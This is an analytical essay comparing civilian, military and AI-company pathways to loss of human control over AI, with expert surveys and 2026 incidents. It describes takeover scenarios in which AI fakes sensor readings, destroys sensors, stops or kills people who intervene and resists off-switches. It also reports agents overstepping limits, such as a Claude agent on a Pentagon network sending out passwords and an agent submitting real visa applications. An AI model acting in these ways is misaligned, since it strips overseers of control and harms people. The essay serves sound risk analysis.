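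Part I differs because its systems only pursue measurable targets. Christiano did not consider robot armies a short-term concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. When things go wrong in this scenario, the videos still look fine, and the problem lies in facts too complicated for people to follow.

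Shulman pointed out that such a system might tamper with the cameras, a danger Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering would leave early hints that a weaker AI could recognise, so tampering would happen only quite late.

He still expected a robot takeover soon after Part I, perhaps within about a year, because technology would be advancing extremely fast. He focused on the earlier period because he saw it as the last chance to avoid disaster. Even Part I therefore leads to a transfer of force, but after people have lost the ability to steer society.

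Shulman doubted that a world between human control and AI takeover would last. If AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage. If they could no longer undo it, they would lose almost everything. He could also imagine AI taking over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's robot army still obeyed people. Coercive power would then pass to AI one country at a time, and the remaining human governments would have AI-run states as neighbours.

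### An army that its commanders don't understand

Christiano told a more detailed story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He assumed that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he actually expects. In the story, defence companies use AI to design drones, and AI helps the Pentagon decide which to buy. Officials expect AI to direct the drones in battle because people won't be able to follow what is happening.

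People can judge this army only by its results, such as whether American cities stay safe in war games. In one game, the drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything there look fine. The developers fix this by checking satellites and other sources. But the army keeps getting more complicated, until automated companies build it, automated systems buy it, and the people in charge no longer understand it.

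For a time, people could still shut everything down and leave the new factories idle while experts investigated. As in Part I, fear of military weakness discourages any country from doing this alone, and a country's own AI can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on.

AI also gains coercive power through city governments. Once drones can steal, kidnap and extort without anyone tracing them to an owner, every city needs automated defences. New rules later make attacks traceable, but people don't understand the rules or the surveillance behind them. Eventually they can only find out whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons by asking another AI. AI maintains the checks that should stop anyone from building a private army, but its only real goal is that nobody reports a problem.

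In the end, machines seize data centres and destroy the sensors that might reveal what they are doing. "Humans who would try to intervene are stopped or killed", but the story doesn't say whether the army, a hidden force or some other group of machines does this. The story shows no major war beforehand and no mutiny by the army. AI succeeds mainly because every report looks good, so most people have no reason to order a shutdown and it needs force only against the few who try to intervene.

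Christiano also suggests a version in which the AI hides some other goal, as in a treacherous turn. This AI doesn't need to fake what the sensors show, as long as it can stop people from taking back the resources it controls. He expects failure would usually come somewhat earlier in this version. Force matters more here because people may be able to see what has gone wrong.

In the story, the world goes from somewhat strange to completely transformed in about three years, which Christiano thought a bit fast. He considered a slower change much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problem. An army that replaced its equipment over 30 years could also keep officers who understood the older systems.

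### States that no longer need soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a state's reliance on human soldiers and police gives citizens influence over it. States that needed a motivated army of ordinary people had a reason to educate them and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. If a government treats these people or their families too badly, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot.

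AI soldiers and police would remove much of this restraint. A government might also use AI surveillance to predict a protest and stop it before it grew, so citizens could no longer resort to revolution.

A state income for people who had lost their wages could make the imbalance worse, because they would depend even more on a state that no longer needed their taxes or military service. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

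This explains how citizens could lose the power to resist their government, but not how the government could lose control of its machines, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute mainly to its dependence on AI. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In the extreme case, the state comes to treat human involvement in decisions as a source of delay or a security risk, and ends it.

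That last step is the least developed part of their argument. A stubborn president could ignore the advice and order the robots to shut down the data centres. If the robots were as obedient as the argument allows, they would obey. The president would need a strong reason to hold back, such as the fear that a rival country would take advantage of the chaos.

### Would people and AI fight or make a deal?

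People who saw that they were losing control might want to use their soldiers while they still had them. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this choice with the bargaining model, which political scientists use to explain why most conflicts don't end in war.

AI and people have to divide resources worth 1 in total. A war destroys a share *d* of them, and the winner takes what is left. If AI would win with probability *p*, a war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people.

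Suppose AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. War is then worth 0.24 to AI and 0.56 to people. These add up to only 0.8, so both sides do better with any deal that gives AI between 0.24 and 0.44 of the resources.

They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If AI puts its own chance at 60 per cent and people put theirs at 80 per cent, AI won't accept less than 0.48 and people won't accept less than 0.64. Those demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole, so no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. Each side has a reason to bluff, and people who assume that AI will always be docile may think they can't lose.

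Even if both sides agree on the odds, they may fight because one can't trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose they have to divide the resources in each of two years, and whoever wins a war this year keeps everything that is left in both. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. If each year's resources count as 1, fighting now is worth 0.64 a year to people, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, AI can offer them everything this year, but next year it has to leave them only 0.16, which is what fighting would then be worth to them. Waiting therefore gives them at most 1.16, so they do better by attacking now. AI could promise them more for next year, but nothing would force it to keep its word.

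Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of striking before a rival becomes stronger. An off-switch creates a similar problem, because an AI that accepted one would become weaker and so less able to hold people to their side of the deal.

Such a war might also be hard to limit. Armies often spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare theirs, but AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. Its data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them would endanger the people living nearby.

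This argument strengthens the objection to the gradual scenarios because it gives people a reason to act early. But they first have to see AI as an opponent, and in most gradual scenarios they see it as a collection of useful services. The speed of the change also matters. Goldstein cites James Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to avoid war if power shifts smoothly, while sudden jumps are more dangerous.

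People could therefore lose their power peacefully if the shift were gradual. If AI's chance of winning a war rose slowly from 30 to 90 per cent, the least that people would accept instead of fighting would fall from 0.56 to 0.08. They might make a small concession at each stage because fighting would leave them worse off, until they had almost nothing left to bargain with.

Goldstein's analysis covers only AI whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. A much stronger AI would risk little by fighting and have less reason to make a deal. The model also treats people as one side and AI as the other, though governments might disagree about whether to fight and AI systems might compete with one another.

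### Coups that leave a person in charge

A small group of people could also use automated force to take power for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a few officials could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. The research organisation Forethought adds in its online summary of the paper that AI workers could be loyal to a single leader, or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It names heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies.

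*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to a coup. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

A successful coup would leave its leaders in control of the AI, so preventing a coup and preventing loss of control call for different remedies. Making military AI perfectly obedient would prevent it from ignoring orders but would make a coup easier. AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the restraint that human soldiers provide, but people would have to trust armed machines to decide when to disobey.

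Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Both measures could also help against a misaligned AI, because an audit might reveal hidden goals as well as secret loyalties, and one supplier's robots might be able to stop another's. A successful coup could also lead to loss of control, because a dictator who had replaced all the guards with AI would have no human guards to stop the AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

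### Do the gradual scenarios need a military stage?

Loss of control lasts only if people at some point become unable to reverse it by force. This can happen without a battle or a robot army. Human soldiers need fuel, pay and working radios, and an AI that ran the companies supplying these could make it hard for an army to act. But soldiers can live on stockpiles for a while and seize a fuel depot, so withholding supplies would work poorly against a government that moved quickly.

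Misleading the people in command could also be enough for some time, but it would have to work on all their successors too. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that some leader would order a shutdown, the chance of no such order would be 36 per cent over 20 years and 8 per cent over 50. For the loss of control to be permanent, a shutdown order has to fail when someone gives it. The gradual scenarios therefore need AI to gain control of force, or at least the ability to block its use, but this can happen long after people begin to lose control in civilian life.

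AI can gain coercive power in Part I after people have lost the ability to steer, but in Part II it needs that power before it stops cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues don't date the transfer because they expect the economy and the state to change together.

Until AI holds coercive power, a government that recognises the problem still has a clear way to regain control, though it may be extremely expensive. Keeping people in the police and armed forces could therefore preserve that option even in a heavily automated economy. Those people would also need their own supplies and a way to find out what is happening without relying on the AI.

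## Which observations would favour one pathway over another?

An observation favours a pathway only if it is more likely under that pathway than under the others. Suppose a reader thinks that armed forces and civilian institutions are equally likely to lose control first. A finding then emerges that had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the military pathway is right and a 20 per cent chance if the civilian one is. The reader should now consider the military pathway three times as likely as the civilian one, or 75 per cent against 25. If the finding had a 90 per cent chance of appearing either way, the reader should stay at 50–50, however alarming it is.

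Most news about growing AI use favours neither the civilian nor the military pathway. American firms are taking up AI quickly, and the Autonomous Warfare Command will be the Pentagon's first new combatant command since 2019, according to The Straits Times. Both developments are likely whichever pathway is right, and even if people never lose control of AI.

### What each pathway predicts

The table lists five observations that could favour one pathway over another. The last column is a reading of the public record up to early December 2026.

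| Observation | Civilian locus | Military locus | Company locus | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people first can't work without AI | Offices, banks or ministries | Targeting, air defence or cyber units | The developer's own research | No confirmed case, though AI does most work in software |
| Who can refuse or override AI | Managers, at a price they won't pay | Officers, without the time or evidence to do it | Staff, who see no clear reason to | People mostly keep the authority, but some officers say they had 20 seconds |
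| Whether warnings lead to a stop | No, because rivals would take the customers | No, because the enemy might not stop | No, because rivals are close and the evidence is unclear | Two AI companies paused some work while the Pentagon expanded |
| Whether states remove developers' limits | Makes little difference | Yes, because armies want AI that never refuses | Makes little difference to the first failure | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on limits |
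| Where AI takes unsanctioned actions | In customers' systems, or nowhere | In weapons or military networks | In training and tests | Mostly in company training and tests |

The last row includes "or nowhere" to cover gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI breaking a rule. A bank AI's record of never breaking a rule is therefore not evidence against the civilian pathway.

The Pentagon's reliance on Claude seems to favour the military pathway, although an interviewee in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Until recently, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, recalls when defence leaders realised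 how indispensable Anthropic was.

In May the Pentagon signed deals to put other companies' AI on those networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counts seven companies, and DefenseScoop (2026) counts eight. The leaders therefore seem to have feared losing a supplier, which a bank could fear just as much. If a unit could not do its job in an exercise with every company's AI switched off, that would be much better evidence for the military locus.

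Whether developers' limits are removed is a more useful test, since armies have a particular reason to want AI that never refuses. The May agreements allow "lawful operational use". But a government might also insist on such terms just to stop a supplier from cutting it off, which would leave people in the government with more control over their AI.

The government has also been inconsistent. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations while the department argued in court that the company was a security risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, citing the Financial Times, adds that it is unclear whether the model was used in any live operation. Anthropic's exclusion somewhat favours the military pathway, but it would favour it much more if an AI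 then did serious harm that the old limits would have prevented.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence against the company locus than they seem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also retrains Agent-4 before carrying on. In a real correction, the company would find the cause before resuming. The two barriers that OpenAI added before it restarted training can contain a misbehaving agent even if the company doesn't know why it misbehaved.

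Nobody outside the armed forces has seen how they would respond to a comparable warning. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes that line and reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners. Respondents said that no institution has a procedure for acting on a sign of lost control. Twenty-six per cent thought that operators would find it difficult or impossible to detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Another 48 per cent said this would depend entirely on how the system had been set up.

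### How much does military silence reveal?

No armed force has publicly reported an AI system that refused an order to stop. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such an incident is to become public.

Suppose that serious incidents happen independently and three are expected over some period. If *m* is the number expected to become public, the chance of hearing of none is e^(−*m*). With full disclosure, *m* is 3 and the chance is about 5 per cent, so hearing of none would be surprising. If only one incident in ten becomes public, *m* is 0.3 and the chance is about 74 per cent.

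A comparison with a safer force, one expected to have only 0.3 incidents in the same period, gives the weight of this evidence:

| Disclosure | Chance of silence, 3 incidents expected | Chance of silence, 0.3 expected | Odds in favour of the safer force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 5% | 74% | 15 to 1 |
| One in ten | 74% | 97% | 1.3 to 1 |

A reader who started at 50–50 and heard of no incidents would become 94 per cent confident that the force was the safer one if every incident were disclosed, but only 57 per cent confident if one in ten were. Public silence is therefore weak evidence of military safety. These figures are illustrative, because nobody outside the armed forces knows the real disclosure rate. If a reporting rule brought half of all incidents to light, the chance of hearing of none from the more dangerous force would drop to 22 per cent, and silence would be stronger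 evidence of safety.

The real rate is probably low, because armed forces classify much of what they do. In October the Pentagon began a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Pentagon says its procedures for classifying and declassifying material are outdated, so the programme might lead it to release more.

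Contractors have their own reasons to stay quiet. On 29 October, WIRED reported that an employee of the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon network that holds restricted but unclassified information and that several intelligence agencies use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the employee gave the agent login details to automate some programming, and it ran there for two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to a website that a government agency had flagged as risky.

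WIRED's unnamed sources said Accenture did not at first report this to the government, although contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours. An outside expert noted that contractors can fear losing business if they disclose a breach. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, but IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) notes that the company did not say whether it denies that the connection took place. The Pentagon declined to comment.

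If the report is accurate, a person caused much of the problem by handing over the login details, and no weapon was involved, so the incident is poor evidence that military AI has slipped out of control. It is better evidence about how such incidents are disclosed, because the public heard of it months later and only because somebody talked to a journalist.

### Why company incidents are easier to find

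Almost all known cases of AI agents breaking rules come from developers, partly because developers employ people to look for them. Suppose an AI company and a bank each run agents 20,000 times, and the agents at both take an unsanctioned action once in every 1,000 runs. Each organisation then has 20 incidents. The company's evaluators read the records closely and catch 18 incidents, while the bank notices one. Comparing those totals would make the company's agents seem 18 times as dangerous as the bank's, even though both sets of agents break rules at the same rate.

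Company tests can also provoke bad behaviour that ordinary customers would seldom see. For example, OpenAI asked its agents to exploit software flaws before the attack on Hugging Face, and few banks would ask that of theirs.

Developers miss incidents too. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't work, so the model went to the real State Department website. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were unharmed. The public learned of the applications only in the autumn.

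The Hugging Face attack therefore can't show that companies are more likely than banks or armies to lose control. To test that, someone would have to search all three equally thoroughly, for instance by having the same evaluators examine a random sample of agent records from each.

### One model in three settings

An incident may also be hard to classify as civilian or military. In the Accenture case, a private contractor's employee connected an AI company's agent to a military network.

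The same models increasingly work in all three settings. Anthropic uses Claude to write most of its own code. The journalist Poulson reports in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was part of the Maven targeting software during the strikes on Iran, and that in July the Federal Communications Commission, a civilian agency, restarted a trial of Claude under a one-dollar contract. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's chatbot website on 31 August.

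A hidden fault in one of these models could therefore reach all three settings, but its effects might differ because developers adapt their models for different customers. Anthropic reportedly sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA, partly to adapt its models.

The pathways are not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities need not add up to one. Suppose the chance that people lose control by some date is 25 per cent in civilian life, 20 per cent inside AI companies and 15 per cent in the armed forces. The chance of losing control in at least one setting could then be anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent. It would be 25 per cent if the other two failures happened only alongside the civilian one, perhaps because all three settings used the same model. It would be 60 per cent, the sum of the three, if no two ever happened together, and 49 per cent if the three were independent.

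Classifying scenarios by where control is *first* lost puts each in a single pathway, apart from ties. But when a faulty model spreads quickly, the answer may depend on whether loss of control is dated from when training creates the fault or from when somebody first fails to correct it. Because the pathways overlap, the discovery of a hidden goal in a widely used model would make all three more likely, even if it favoured the company pathway over the other two.

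### Which scenarios do experts find likely?

With so little direct evidence, expert opinion might seem a useful substitute. In August 2020, three researchers sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
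- influence-seeking systems fail together, as in Part II of *What failure looks like*
- systems pursue what is easy to measure, as in Part I
- AI worsens a war between humans, and their deliberate actions cause the catastrophe
- somebody misuses AI on purpose.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five options and 20 per cent for "other". Individual answers differed widely, so the similar medians don't show that respondents agreed the five were about equally likely. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options 10 per cent or less, while every option received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

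The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since respondents answered it more than two years before GPT-4. Even then, it could not have ranked the three loci. The war scenario covers catastrophes that people cause deliberately, so a flash war between machines fits it badly, and the single hostile system could come from either a company or an army. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

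Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 87 per cent of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent.

When respondents chose their top three threats from AI to national security, 39 per cent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. On a separate list of military concerns, 62 per cent put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command in their top three. Comparing these percentages can't establish whether respondents consider a flash war more likely than gradual disempowerment, because they chose the two items from different lists. "Ceding agency" could also happen as easily in an army as in an office.

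The respondents came through professional networks, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey also closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Respondents therefore could not consider the best evidence so far for the company locus.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, and let them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts saw a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and so do the risks themselves, since a race can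 lead somebody to release a dangerous model. The experts also rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, but the sector that suffers most from a failure may not be the one where it began.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Almost all chose loss of control rather than an AI race, organisational failures or malicious use. According to the study, these are not independent judgements, because the models probably repeat their training data, including published polls of experts.

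None of these surveys asked where people would first lose control. A better survey could ask experts to assume that people had lost control, then divide the probability of where it happened first among civilian, military and company settings. A separate question could cover what kept people from correcting the failure. An expert who expects a company's mistake to persist because of an arms race could then report both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a similar method, asking a panel to forecast particular harms under different assumptions about how fast AI improves.
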